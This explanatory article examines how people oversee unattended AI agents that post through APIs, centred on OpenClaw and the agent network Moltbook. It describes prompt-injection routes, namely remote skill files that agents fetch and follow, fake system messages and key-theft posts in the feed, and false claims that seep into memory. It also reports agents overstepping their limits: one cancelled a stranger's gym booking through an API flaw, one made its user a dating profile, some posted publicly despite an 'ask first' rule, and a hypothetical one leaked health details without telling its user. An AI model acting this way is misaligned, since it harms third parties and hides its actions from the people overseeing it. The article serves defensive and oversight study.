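# Human oversight of AI agents that post and act through APIs

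## How an unattended agent works and where a human can oversee it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Most people use agents as assistants, typing a request, watching some of the steps and reading the answer. An unattended agent starts and finishes its work without a person watching or approving each step. It runs on a schedule, reads a social network, a code repository or an inbox, and may post a comment or change a file hours before its operator (the person or organisation that sets it up and holds its accounts) next checks on it. It uses these services through APIs, which are interfaces that let software send requests without using the screens made for people.

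Human oversight of an agent means that people can know what it is doing, stop it, and find out afterwards who answers for the result. Chatbot users provide much of this oversight simply by reading the replies to their questions, but somebody has to arrange it for an unattended agent. Second Thoughts' *We Just Got a Peek at How Crazy a World With AI* describes a range from chatbots, whose only link to the world is the user, to agents that ask permission before risky steps, to a program called OpenClaw, which "can initiate new actions at any time".

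### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, schedule and accounts. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it several times, once after trademark complaints from the AI company Anthropic, and it became OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. That week the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for agents, and the two became famous together. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. Meta bought Moltbook in March, as Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*.

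The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on August 30, 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports changes to installation, memory, skills, automations and security. Another release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), followed in October. By then, always-on assistants had spread well beyond hobbyists. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) lists OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and Grok Bot as examples for ordinary consumers. OpenClaw's scheduling changed considerably during the year, so experiments on the January or April version describe somewhat different software from what an operator installs in December.

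### The parts

The language model usually runs on the computers of a model vendor, the company that hosts it and keeps account-linked logs of calls to the model. The framework sends the model a body of text, called the context. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, run a command or contact a web service. The framework carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends the context back to the model, repeating this until the model returns a final reply. The model has no direct access to the network, so every action passes through the framework, which is therefore the natural place for a gate or a log.

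To act on a service, an agent needs an account there and usually an API key, a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of identity. OpenClaw stores credentials on the operator's machine, outside the agent's working folder. Anyone who has a copy of a key can use it. Wilson and colleagues mention a reported breach in February 2026 that exposed about 1.5 million keys belonging to Moltbook agents. Someone with one of those keys could have posted under that agent's name without access to the agent itself.

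The working folder holds the configuration files, which are in plain text and which the agent reads at the start of a session. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists AGENTS.md for operating rules, SOUL.md for persona and tone, USER.md for facts about the user, and IDENTITY.md for the agent's name. An operator can write these files without programming. The folder can also hold skill files, which are text instructions for using a particular service.

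*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of agent memory. Short-term memory is the current context, which consists of the conversation so far, tool results and loaded files. When it grows too long, the framework replaces older turns with a summary. Long-term memory consists of text files, mainly MEMORY.md for lasting facts and a dated log for each day. Anything the agent or operator writes to these files can be loaded into a later session.

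The last part is the heartbeat, a scheduled wake-up when the agent checks its services and decides whether to act. Early versions kept the list of things to check in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which the current software no longer reads. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a periodic check is now an ordinary scheduled job with its own prompt and settings, and a new installation comes with one that runs every 30 minutes.

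### One cycle, step by step

Wilson and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026. Each agent had about 400 sessions, one every 25 minutes.

1. **The schedule fires.** The scheduler belongs to the Gateway, the OpenClaw process that runs continuously on the operator's machine, and it starts the job whether or not anyone is awake. In the Moltbook study it sent the agent one line: "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage with the platform." The operator can disable the job, delete it, confine it to certain hours, or shut down the Gateway, without which no schedule fires.

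2. **The framework loads the files.** It joins a base prompt, the configuration files and a list of available skills into one context. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* adds that the list gives only each skill's name, description and location. A person can read and edit all these files beforehand. So, by default, can the agent, and an operator who wrote SOUL.md in January may not know what it contains in March. Wilson and colleagues withheld write access to that file for this reason.

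3. **The agent fetches the feed.** It sends a request with its API key, and the platform returns recent posts, which go straight into the context. Strangers wrote those posts. Some may contain prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as instructions. An operator could find the same posts in the transcript later, but nothing brings them to the operator's attention.

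4. **The model selects an action.** It may return a call to post, comment or vote, or it may return nothing to do. If it drafts a post, the full text now exists on the operator's machine and nobody outside has read it. An approval prompt, a request that a person allow an action before the agent takes it, would do the most good here.

5. **The post goes out.** The platform checks the key and its rate limits and publishes. Its staff can remove the post or suspend the account, and the operator can delete it, though by this time other agents may have read it and replied.

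6. **The agent updates its memory and ends the run.** The transcript keeps the messages and tool calls, and the agent may add notes to its memory files. The operator can open these and correct them before the next cycle loads them.

The operator can check on the agent at every stage, but every check except an approval prompt, which the operator has to switch on, depends on the operator remembering to look.

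### When nobody reads the reply

In a chat, a wrong answer does little harm until the reader acts on it, and the reader has a chance to notice an odd claim first. An agent that posts by API publishes its output before the operator reads it, and the operator may never read it. OpenClaw's scheduler, by its own description, can deliver output to a chat channel, to another program, "or nowhere". In its May 2026 documentation, OpenClaw gave "none" as the default destination for heartbeat output.

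Zhang and colleagues found that in the January version, the chat window showed neither the heartbeat prompt nor the tool calls that followed. If the model concluded that nothing needed attention, it replied with a fixed code word and the framework suppressed the message, so only alerts reached the operator. The November version improves on this by sending the results of the default check to the operator as a direct message, but a run can still end silently if the model replies NO_REPLY. In both versions, the model judges what deserves the operator's attention. An agent that has misread a situation badly enough to post something harmful has probably also misjudged whether the operator would want to know about it.

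Sometimes an agent does tell its user what it has done. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent working on an Australian gym's booking site. The agent had discovered that the API let anyone cancel other people's reservations, had tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and told its user that they had moved up from fourth place to third. The user learned of it because the agent was answering in a conversation. If the agent had done the same in a scheduled run whose output nobody received, the user would have moved up without knowing why. Something closer to this happened to Jack Luo, a computer science student, in February 2026. He had connected his agent to several agent platforms to see what it could do, and later found that it had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening matches.

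Input that the operator hasn't read also causes problems, because a background check, or heartbeat, shares its context with the operator's own conversation by default. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on a private copy of Moltbook. They gave five OpenClaw agents different personas, let each read a misleading post during a heartbeat, and then set a task on the same subject. For example, an agent might read a post recommending a version of a software package with a known security flaw, then be asked which version to install. The posts contained no hidden commands. When a moderator appeared to have written the post and every comment agreed with it, the agent with a "bold" persona gave misled answers 61 percent of the time and the "skeptical" one 17 percent. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the moderator's authority, and anyone can fake agreement by opening several accounts.

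The false claims could also outlast the session. When the user casually asked the agent to note anything interesting from the day, the claim reached long-term memory in 27 percent of runs. An explicit request to review the session and save useful findings raised this to 91 percent, and in a fresh session afterwards the agent gave misled answers 76 percent of the time, or 42 percent if it could search the web. When the user didn't ask the agent to save anything, no false claims reached long-term memory. The exact rates should be given little weight, because all five agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now old model, and another copy of that model did the grading. The route itself comes from the system's design, and the default check in the November version still runs in the agent's main conversation, although an operator can move it to a separate one.

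### Who can see what

Four parties have a stake in what the agent does, and each has a different view.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Configuration files, memory, transcripts, run history | Harm that nobody reports back | The job, the Gateway, the agent's use of its keys |
| Model vendor | The text going into and out of the model, and the account that pays | Events after the tool call, unless a result comes back into the context | The account's access to the model |
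| Platform | Requests made with the agent's key, their timing, the published text | The configuration files, and whether a person dictated the post | The post and the account |
| Affected person | The published text, or only its effect | The operator, the instructions, often the fact that an agent was involved | Nothing directly; can complain to the platform |

The framework sends the whole context with each call, so the model vendor can also see the configuration files and the fetched posts. But a vendor handles an enormous number of calls and has little reason to look at any one of them until somebody complains. OpenClaw can also use models running on the operator's own machine, in which case no vendor is involved.

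The person at the top of the gym's waiting list, a fair example of the affected party, would have seen a cancelled booking, while the gym would have seen a valid request to its API. Only the operator can trace the whole chain of events, but an operator who set up an agent so as not to have to watch it has little occasion to do so.

### Before, during and after

Before a run, an operator oversees an agent through configuration and permissions, for example by limiting a scheduled job to named tools. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* says that a job the operator creates without naming any tools gets all of them, while a job an agent creates gets no more than the agent had at that moment. When a user keeps asking for the same task, the agent offers to automate it, restates the timing and the task in plain words, and waits for the user to agree. It then does one visible test run. OpenClaw's *How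 automations work* says that "what you approve is exactly what the schedule will produce". That is roughly true of a reminder, but an agent that reads a public feed gets different input every time, so the test shows the operator only one sample of what the schedule will produce.

During a run, a human can oversee an agent by approving its actions, monitoring it or stopping it. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent can by default run any command on the operator's own machine without asking for approval. (Inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, the default is to refuse commands.) An agent that posts by running a command therefore posts without asking unless the operator has tightened the setting. If the operator has done so, a scheduled run pauses and sends a request for approval. Answering "Always allow" lets later runs of that job proceed without asking.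 If the request can't reach anyone, the software refuses the command by default. In isolated scheduled runs, which start with a fresh context, OpenClaw's developers tell the model that "no one is present to clarify or approve". The final reply must be finished work, so the agent normally can't use it to request input from a person.

The scheduler stops most isolated agent runs after 60 minutes unless the operator sets another limit. It also reports failures and disables a job after repeated errors. These checks detect technical failures, so a run that publishes a post full of false statements counts as successful if the platform accepts the post. Ending a run does not recall a request the agent has already sent.

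Oversight after a run involves records, attribution and liability. Until the migration, heartbeats left fewer records than other automations. In August 2026, OpenClaw still listed task records as "never created" for heartbeats and "always created" for other automations. Periodic checks now go into the same run history as every other job. According to OpenClaw's release notes, since version 2.0 that history has shown separately whether a job ran, whether its result was delivered and whether the whole request was completed. This helps an operator find a broken job. An audit record must also let someone other than the operator reconstruct what the agent read, did and was told. The session transcript comes close to that, but it is stored in a database on the operator's machine, where an outsider with a complaint cannot access it.

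An outsider has to start with attribution, which means linking an observed action to the operator or account responsible for it. The platform can link a post to an API key, and the vendor can link model calls to a paying customer, but connecting those records takes cooperation between companies that may have no dealings with each other. Liability, or legal responsibility for the harm, depends on the result of attribution, because an injured person who cannot find the operator can turn only to the companies.

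## The Moltbook skill file: instructions an agent fetches from a website

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. Only agents are meant to post, comment and vote there, while people watch. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Matt Schlicht started by buying a Mac mini, installing OpenClaw on it and naming his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after the chief executive of Meta. He has said that he wrote none of the site's code and had an AI assistant write it. Moltbook sorts its threads into topic communities called submolts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counts 2,194,643 posts over 60 days, or about 36,600 a day, which is far more than anyone could read.

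An operator adds an agent to Moltbook by sending it one sentence, telling it to read the site's skill file and follow the instructions to join. Willison captured this sentence from Moltbook's home page. The agent does the rest, except for one step that needs a person.

The skill file is a long plain-text page on Moltbook's website. Moltbook has rewritten parts of it since the launch, and ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills, has copies of two versions. ClawHub's *Moltbook* has the older text (version 0.1.0), and ClawHub's *moltbook* has a later one (version 1.0.0).

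### Joining and posting

The agent registers itself by sending Moltbook a name and a description. It gets back an API key, a verification code and a claim link, and passes the link on to its operator. In the older version of the skill file, the operator claimed the agent by posting a verification tweet. In the later version, the operator first confirms an email address, which also gives them access to a dashboard where they can view the agent's activity and replace its key.

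Moltbook presents the claim as accountability, because it holds that people own their bots' behaviour. But a claim shows only that somebody with an X account once accepted the agent. That person need never come back, and may not be the one who decides what it posts. Most agents haven't been claimed at all. In early June 2026 Moltbook counted about 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human.

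An agent can publish a post with a single request containing its key, the name of a submolt, a title and the text. With the same key it can comment, vote, follow other agents, edit its profile and delete its posts. Moltbook limits established agents to one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments a day, and sets tighter limits for an agent's first 24 hours. In the later version, a post may also stay hidden until the agent solves an arithmetic problem about lobsters, written in scrambled text, which it must do within five minutes. An AI moderator removes posts about cryptocurrency from submolts that haven't chosen to allow them.

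These checks limit spam and, less reliably, people posing as agents, since a person can give the puzzle to a language model. None of them lets the operator read the text before it is published, so an agent that kept within the limits could publish 48 posts and 50 comments a day without anyone approving them.

### The heartbeat routine

Registering doesn't give an agent a reason to return, so Moltbook asks it to add a task to its own HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist that OpenClaw read at each wake-up in early 2026. In the older version, the task was to fetch a second file from Moltbook's website at intervals of at least four hours "and follow it", and then record the time. Moltbook adds a little social pressure by comparing an agent with a heartbeat to a friend who texts the group chat regularly, and one without to a friend who disappears for months.

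Glama's *Moltbook*, a page on a directory of tools for agents, summarises the second file as it stood in February. Once a day the agent checked whether the skill had a new version. It confirmed that its operator had claimed it, looked at its private messages and the feed, and considered posting if it hadn't done so for 24 hours. Then it browsed, voted and commented. The last step was to notify its human "only when needed".

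According to Glama, an agent was supposed to involve its human in four cases: a request for a private conversation, a controversial mention, a problem with the account, and a question only the human could answer. Routine upvotes, friendly replies and general browsing did not require the human. This is reasonable if the aim is to spare people trivial messages, but the list covers only what other agents do to the agent and what the agent needs from its operator. It leaves out what the agent publishes, so the agent could post publicly without permission even though it had to ask before talking privately with one other agent.

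### A post that nobody reports

Suppose a bookkeeper has an agent that manages her calendar. Its USER.md file gives her name, her employer and her Tuesday hospital appointments for a thyroid condition, so that the agent can keep those mornings free. One afternoon the heartbeat fires while she is at work. The agent hasn't posted for a day, so it considers posting. One of the ideas in the later skill file is to share something the agent helped its human with that day. It writes a warm post about rearranging a week of meetings so that its human, who keeps the books for a dental practice in Leeds, could rest after her thyroid treatment.

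The agent now has to decide whether to tell the bookkeeper. No one has asked for a private conversation, the post is friendly, and the account is in order. The agent also has no question for her, because the answers were in its files. It therefore ends the run with one of the sample replies in Glama's summary, "HEARTBEAT_OK - Checked Moltbook, all good!" The framework suppresses the message because it starts with HEARTBEAT_OK, so she receives nothing. If the agent had picked a more detailed format, she might have learned that it had posted something, but not what it had said.

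The bookkeeper is a made-up example, but agents do give away this sort of detail. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among interacting agents, describes a thread that began with a neutral prompt. In early replies, agents volunteered names, ages, employers and health information, and later agents added family details that nobody had requested.

She would probably not hear about the post from anyone else either. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 59.6 percent of Moltbook posts get no comments. When a post does get comments, the first typically arrives within 55 seconds, so other agents would have read it long before she could delete it.

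OpenClaw isn't the only agent framework that allows this kind of silence. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the documentation for another framework, describes scheduled runs that can end with a marker that sends the user nothing, although approval prompts and failures stay visible. An operator can avoid the problem by replacing "only when needed" with a rule that requires no judgement, such as forwarding the full text of every post. This works best if a separate program forwards the posts, because the model could skip the step. However, the operator may soon stop reading so many messages.

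### Whoever edits the page

The bookkeeper could have read her agent's instructions before it first followed them, but she couldn't have read future versions in advance. At each heartbeat, the agent fetches the current file and follows whatever it contains. An edit on Moltbook's server therefore reaches every agent that uses the routine at its next check, with no installation, restart or message to the operator. An employee, an intruder or a new owner could make that edit. Operators who set up agents in January were trusting Schlicht's site, but since March the same checklist line has sent their agents to a site that belongs to Meta.

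The two copies on ClawHub give an idea of how much can change in an ordinary revision.

| Subject | Older copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Every four hours or more | Every 30 minutes |
| Claim | Tweet | Email, then tweet |
| Following other agents | "Should be RARE" | Encouraged after upvoting a few of an agent's posts |
| Publishing | Immediate | May require a solved puzzle |
| Cryptocurrency posts | No rule | Moltbook removes them by default |

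None of these changes is sinister, and the email step is an improvement. But the advice on following other agents went from strongly discouraging it to mildly encouraging it. An agent that adopted the new interval would go from about six checks a day to 48, which would raise its operator's bill and put far more text from strangers in its context. The interval is in the agent's own checklist, so it would change only if the agent reread the skill file and rewrote the entry. Moltbook invited agents to re-fetch its files at any time to see new features. A change to the heartbeat file itself doesn't require the agent to reread the skill file or rewrite its checklist.

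Control of a page can also pass to someone the author didn't choose. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined skill marketplaces that list skills without hosting them and send each download to the author's project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the author renames the GitHub account, the old name may become free, and whoever registers it can put new files where the marketplace's link still points. The researchers found 121 skills that could be taken over this way, through seven abandoned projects. Most had few users, with a median of 25 downloads on one marketplace, although the most popular had 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names themselves to keep attackers out.

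### What the scans found

ClawHub scans the skills it lists with VirusTotal, which runs files past dozens of antivirus engines, and with OpenClaw's own review, and shows the results at the top of each page. Both rated the older copy of the Moltbook skill "Suspicious". OpenClaw's review mainly flagged the instruction to fetch remote files and follow them, because whoever ran the site could change the agent's behaviour by editing those files. It also flagged that the listing declared no credentials although the skill needs an API key, and that saving the key in a plain file was riskier than necessary. For anyone wanting more assurance, it recommended asking for a static, versioned package, and restricting automatic checks or requiring approval for them.

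For the later copy, VirusTotal again returned "Suspicious", but OpenClaw's review returned "Benign" with high confidence. The skill still contained the fetch-and-follow line, now with a 30-minute interval. The review mentioned the remote files but treated them as normal for this type of skill. The scan of ClawHub's *AyliFox Agent*, a different skill built on Moltbook, again listed the same re-fetching as a concern. Both verdicts are defensible because the skill works as described but also lets a web page direct the agent. An operator who saw only "Benign" would not learn that the web page has this control.

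Such disagreement is normal. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the end of May. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware in a skill's files, flagged 7.8 percent. A pattern search for risky code and text flagged 6.6 percent. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that uses a language model to assess what the instructions would allow an agent to do, flagged 48.7 percent. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9 percent had a flag from only one scanner, and all three scanners flagged only 468.

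VirusTotal and SkillSpector look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final review judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the skills that the review judged only suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged three quarters and VirusTotal about one in eight. A clean result from one scanner therefore rules out little beyond the faults that scanner looks for. The study measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the final verdicts also came from a language model and the researchers released no human labels to check them against. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, whose tools they were comparing.

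Malware scanners can miss a dangerous skill because its harmful instructions are written in ordinary English. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, mentions four hostile test samples that VirusTotal had marked benign. False alarms may be more common. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 skills flagged by two scanners with the software projects around them. In most cases the behaviour made sense in the context of the project, and only 15 skills still looked suspicious. The sample excluded ClawHub, whose skills had no such project to compare with, so it can't be used to estimate how many flags on ClawHub skills are false.

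A scan can show that a skill asks for a key, fetches remote files or contains a known virus on the day of the scan, but not what the remote file will contain next week or what a particular model will do after reading it. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three scanners fully captures how a skill behaves in use, and they recommend running skills in a sandbox and recording what the agent does. This gives better evidence of the agent's behavior, but it still tests only the version of the remote file available at the time.

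### Instructions in the feed

The agent fetches the heartbeat file from Moltbook's website and, a moment later, fetches posts from the same site. It should follow instructions in the file but not in the posts. Both end up in the same context, so the model has to distinguish them.

In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and put 18.28 percent in its harmful categories. Most of those were "manipulative" posts (12.88 percent of the total), a category that 10a Labs warns may be too broad. Malicious posts made up 1.48 percent, or 3,378 posts, and a security specialist reviewed them by hand. They included scams, phishing, and attempts to make agents reveal their keys, run commands or install untrusted skills.

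10a Labs gives no separate figure for embedded instructions. Its closest figure covers a single campaign on January 31, in which two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 1,884 posts containing a fake system message with orders to upvote and follow. Those posts made up 0.8 percent of all the posts and appeared before Moltbook introduced its puzzle. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Manik and Wang that found "action-inducing language" in 18.4 percent of posts. That number is close to 10a Labs' total only by coincidence, and the category is much broader than prompt injection, since ordinary advice also urges the reader to do something.

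Even if only 1.48 percent of posts are malicious, an agent that reads the feed all day will encounter many of them. If they had been spread evenly, an agent fetching 25 posts at a time, as in several of the skill file's examples, would have encountered at least one in about 31 percent of its checks. They actually came in bursts, so some checks would have returned many and others none. Keeping an agent to respectable submolts wouldn't have helped much, because 10a Labs found harmful posts in mainstream discussions of trading, tools and automation. The company did not measure how many agents followed the instructions in these posts.

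### False claims that reach memory

Zhang and colleagues showed that a post can do harm without containing instructions. They planted posts with false claims. Some recommended software versions with known security flaws, some promoted the riskier of two invented financial products, and others cited academic papers that don't exist. Each subject had three scenarios. In the first two stages of the study, the heartbeat led the agent directly to the planted post.

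The third stage was closer to real browsing. The planted post was one of 20, the feed kept growing, and OpenClaw trimmed old material from the context as usual. When the user explicitly asked the agent to save useful findings, the false claim reached long-term memory in 28.9 percent of runs, down from 91 percent. In a fresh session, the agents gave misled answers in 17.8 percent of runs, down from 76 percent, or in 11.1 percent if they could search the web. There were only 45 runs (three scenarios in each of three subjects, with five personas), so 17.8 percent is about eight runs, too few for a precise estimate. The results do suggest that a crowded feed reduces the problem without removing it. However, the test used a single planted post, and an agent on Moltbook would return to the feed many times a day.

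Web search was a limited safeguard. In the test without a new session, it left the "bold" persona's overall rate unchanged at 61 percent. An agent could decide not to search, or could search and still believe the post.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an effect they call source laundering. When a user asks an agent to look something up, the answer usually includes a reference the user can check, but the agent may save a claim it picked up during a heartbeat to memory without one. Weeks later, it presents the claim as background knowledge. An operator who opened MEMORY.md would then find a plausible sentence about, for example, a software version, with no sign that it came from a stranger's post.

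### Defences and what they cost

An operator can stop remote edits by pinning the skill, which means saving the skill and heartbeat files locally and deleting the lines that tell the agent to fetch new ones. ClawHub stores its own copy of the files, so installing the skill from there guards against the takeovers that Holzbauer and colleagues found. But remote edits can still reach the agent, because the stored copy tells it to fetch a live page and follow it. However the skill is pinned, it goes out of date. An agent with a January copy would have had no instructions for the puzzle that Moltbook added in February. Any post whose puzzle it didn't solve would have stayed hidden, and Moltbook suspends an account after ten failed or expired attempts in a row. A capable model could probably have worked out what to do from the puzzle's own instructions.

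A pinned copy needs updating from time to time, and someone should read the changes first. Software can easily detect changes to the page and show the operator which lines differ. Machine review is also cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per skill on checking it against its surrounding project. Human review takes more effort, because the later skill file runs to thousands of words and its most consequential edits may look trivial. For example, a new sentence that leads agents to follow other accounts more freely would do no harm if it affected only one agent, but it could change the behaviour of every agent that reads the file.

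OpenClaw offers the option of running background work in a separate session, which keeps the feed out of the conversation where the operator asks for advice. However, an agent that read about a relevant problem overnight then won't have it in context the next morning unless it wrote a note. If the background session can write to MEMORY.md, a false claim from the feed can still reach later conversations, so the operator should also block those writes or require a source for each entry. Zhang and colleagues suggest both isolated sessions and recorded sources, but they tested neither.

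A key with narrow permissions limits what a misled agent can do. ClawHub's review of the later copy recommends giving the Moltbook key only the permissions it needs, but the skill file describes just one kind of key, which can read, post and delete. To restrict the agent further, an operator has to put a small program between it and Moltbook that holds the key and forwards only permitted requests. The agent's other credentials matter more. *SoK* points out that OpenClaw skills run with the agent's full system permissions, so one bad skill can reach passwords, wallets and keys for unrelated services. Running the Moltbook agent under a separate account without access to email or payments removes most of that risk, but it also removes much of what makes a personal assistant useful.

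Pinning the skill file, reviewing it and using separate sessions would not have protected the bookkeeper. Her agent followed an unaltered skill file, and the facts it published were true and came from its own configuration files, which a fresh session also loads. A program that let the agent read Moltbook but held every post for her approval would have let her stop the one about her treatment, provided she read it before approving it.

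## Thirteen agents with different configuration files

An operator who won't read each post can still write the agent's configuration files before it starts. Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University tested how much these files steer an agent in a week-long experiment on Moltbook, comparing thirteen agents over about 400 sessions each. They published the results in May 2026.

### The design

The control agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents differed from it in SOUL.md, the personality file. Oracle was told to speak rarely and cryptically, Explainer was told to explain every idea in full, Contrarian was told to argue against consensus, and Mirror was told to match the tone of whoever it talked to. Another four kept the default files but ran on other models.

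The last four had extra rules at the end of AGENTS.md. The rules let Maverick and Drifter post, join submolts and take positions without waiting for human input. Sentinel and Ghost were told to prefer comments to new threads, avoid strong opinions, and check that each post was necessary, accurate and safe before posting it. If they were unsure, they were not to post. The researchers wiped Drifter's and Ghost's memory files between sessions but let Maverick and Sentinel keep theirs.

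The researchers wrote one HEARTBEAT.md for all thirteen agents, with seven steps to carry out in every session. Each agent had to reply to comments on its posts and choose three of the 25 newest posts to comment on. Writing a post of its own was optional. No agent could edit its own SOUL.md.

The researchers measured the average length of each agent's messages (posts and comments together) and counted the submolts it wrote in. To measure style, they used text matching to count question marks and phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" per sentence, and hedges such as "maybe" per word.

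### What the agents wrote

| Agent | What differed | Words per message | Questions (%) | Contradictions (%) | Hedges (%) | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality | 9.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.00 | 5 |
| Explainer | Personality | 261.5 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Personality | 122.1 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 0.92 | 7 |
| Mirror | Personality | 84.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 0.09 | 4 |
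| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 0.48 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Maverick | Full autonomy, memory | 89.0 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Drifter | Full autonomy, no memory | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Restrictive rules, memory | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.21 | 4 |
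| Ghost | Restrictive rules, no memory | 93.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 0.21 | 11 |

Personality made the most difference. Explainer's messages were 28 times as long as Oracle's, and Contrarian contradicted others about three times as often as the control did. The model also mattered, since Opus wrote more than twice as much per message as Gemini did with the same files.

The operating rules, which an operator would use to restrain an agent, had the least visible effect. Ghost had rules to keep its responses short and think carefully before joining a new submolt, but it wrote the longest messages of the four and appeared in more submolts than any other agent in the study. On average, the two restricted agents wrote longer messages than the two autonomous ones (89 words versus 78) and visited slightly more submolts (7.5 versus 6.5).

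Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost visited many communities (submolts) because an agent without memory can't become attached to particular ones. Sentinel, which had the same restrictions but kept its memory, visited only four. But Drifter also had no memory, and it visited fewer submolts than Maverick, which had memory, so chance would explain the pattern just as well.

### How much one agent per condition can show

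The researchers ran only one agent with each configuration file, so nobody knows how much two identical agents would differ. Each agent reads different posts and gets different replies, and an early choice can influence many later ones if the agent remembers it. Running 400 sessions gives a good estimate of how one agent behaved, but not of how another with the same file would behave. The gap between Oracle and Explainer is probably not due to chance, because it is large and closely matches the instructions in their files. A difference of three or four submolts could easily be due to chance.

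A length limit is also easy to follow. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation between people and a GPT-4o agent that helped them reflect on their careers. The agent kept to its limit on reply length, but it praised people in half of its turns, though told not to flatter them, and almost never challenged them, though told to do so gently. An operator who sees an agent keep to its length limit should not assume that it follows the rest of its configuration file.

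The wake-up messages differed too. The researchers told the control and the personality agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the rule agents to engage according to their AGENTS.md rules, and the model agents only to engage with the platform. This reminded the personality agents of their file in every session, which may have strengthened its effect. All four rule agents contradicted others less than the control did, but this could be due to the wake-up message rather than the rules.

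The choice of model seems to have affected how widely an agent ranged, though Wilson and colleagues conclude that it had little effect and credit the control's breadth to its default files. The Sonnet and GPT agents had the same default files as the control but never left the General submolt, while the control wrote in eight. The Sonnet and GPT agents also talked to each other on Moltbook, so their results aren't fully independent.

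The paper also doesn't report how many posts each agent made, which is a more serious gap for the question of oversight. The restrictive rules mainly asked Sentinel and Ghost to post less. The researchers collected the counts from Moltbook but reported only averages per message and the number of submolts, so a reader can't tell whether either agent obeyed. Ghost may have posted far less than Maverick, in which case its rules worked quite well, or it may have posted more, which would also have given it more chances to reach a new submolt.

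None of the five measures concerns harm. An agent could score the same whether its posts were accurate or false, and whether or not they exposed its operator's private life. Sentinel and Ghost had a rule against following instructions in other agents' posts, but nobody planted such instructions to test the rule. A week is also too short to show whether an agent's behavior drifts as its memory fills up.

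All thirteen agents had the default oversight rule in AGENTS.md, which lists emails, tweets and public posts under the heading "Ask first". All thirteen posted publicly. The extra rules for Maverick and Drifter overrode this line, and the other eleven could reasonably have taken the order to comment in every session as permission. Even so, the agents seem to have followed a specific instruction to act over a general instruction to ask. An operator who keeps the default rule and adds a routine like the one in the Moltbook skill file creates the same conflict, probably without noticing.

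### What a replication would need

A larger sample would help only if the researchers could also see the files. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compares thousands of Moltbook agents with their owners and finds a slight resemblance, with a median correlation of 0.067 across 43 features. The median was about the same (0.074) among the roughly 5,300 pairs in which the agent had no profile text. That suggests the profile isn't the main source of the resemblance, but an agent without a profile may still have a detailed SOUL.md on its operator's machine.

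*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) has a better design. McMillan gave coding agents one trivial rule, to put a marker comment in every function they wrote or changed, and ran each version of the configuration 50 times. By his calculation, this gave at least a 98 percent chance of detecting a 15-point change in compliance. His analysis also accounted for similarities between functions from the same run. Compliance was 67.7 percent with the rule at the top of the file and 61.8 percent with it at the bottom, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only one run of each version, a researcher could easily have mistaken such a difference for a real effect.

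A replication on Moltbook would need many agents per condition and would have to count each agent, rather than each post, as one observation. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two conditions takes about 16 agents in each, or 208 agents for all thirteen conditions. Moltbook's policy allows one agent per person, so a private copy of the site, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, would be more practical. It would also let the researchers show every agent the same feed.

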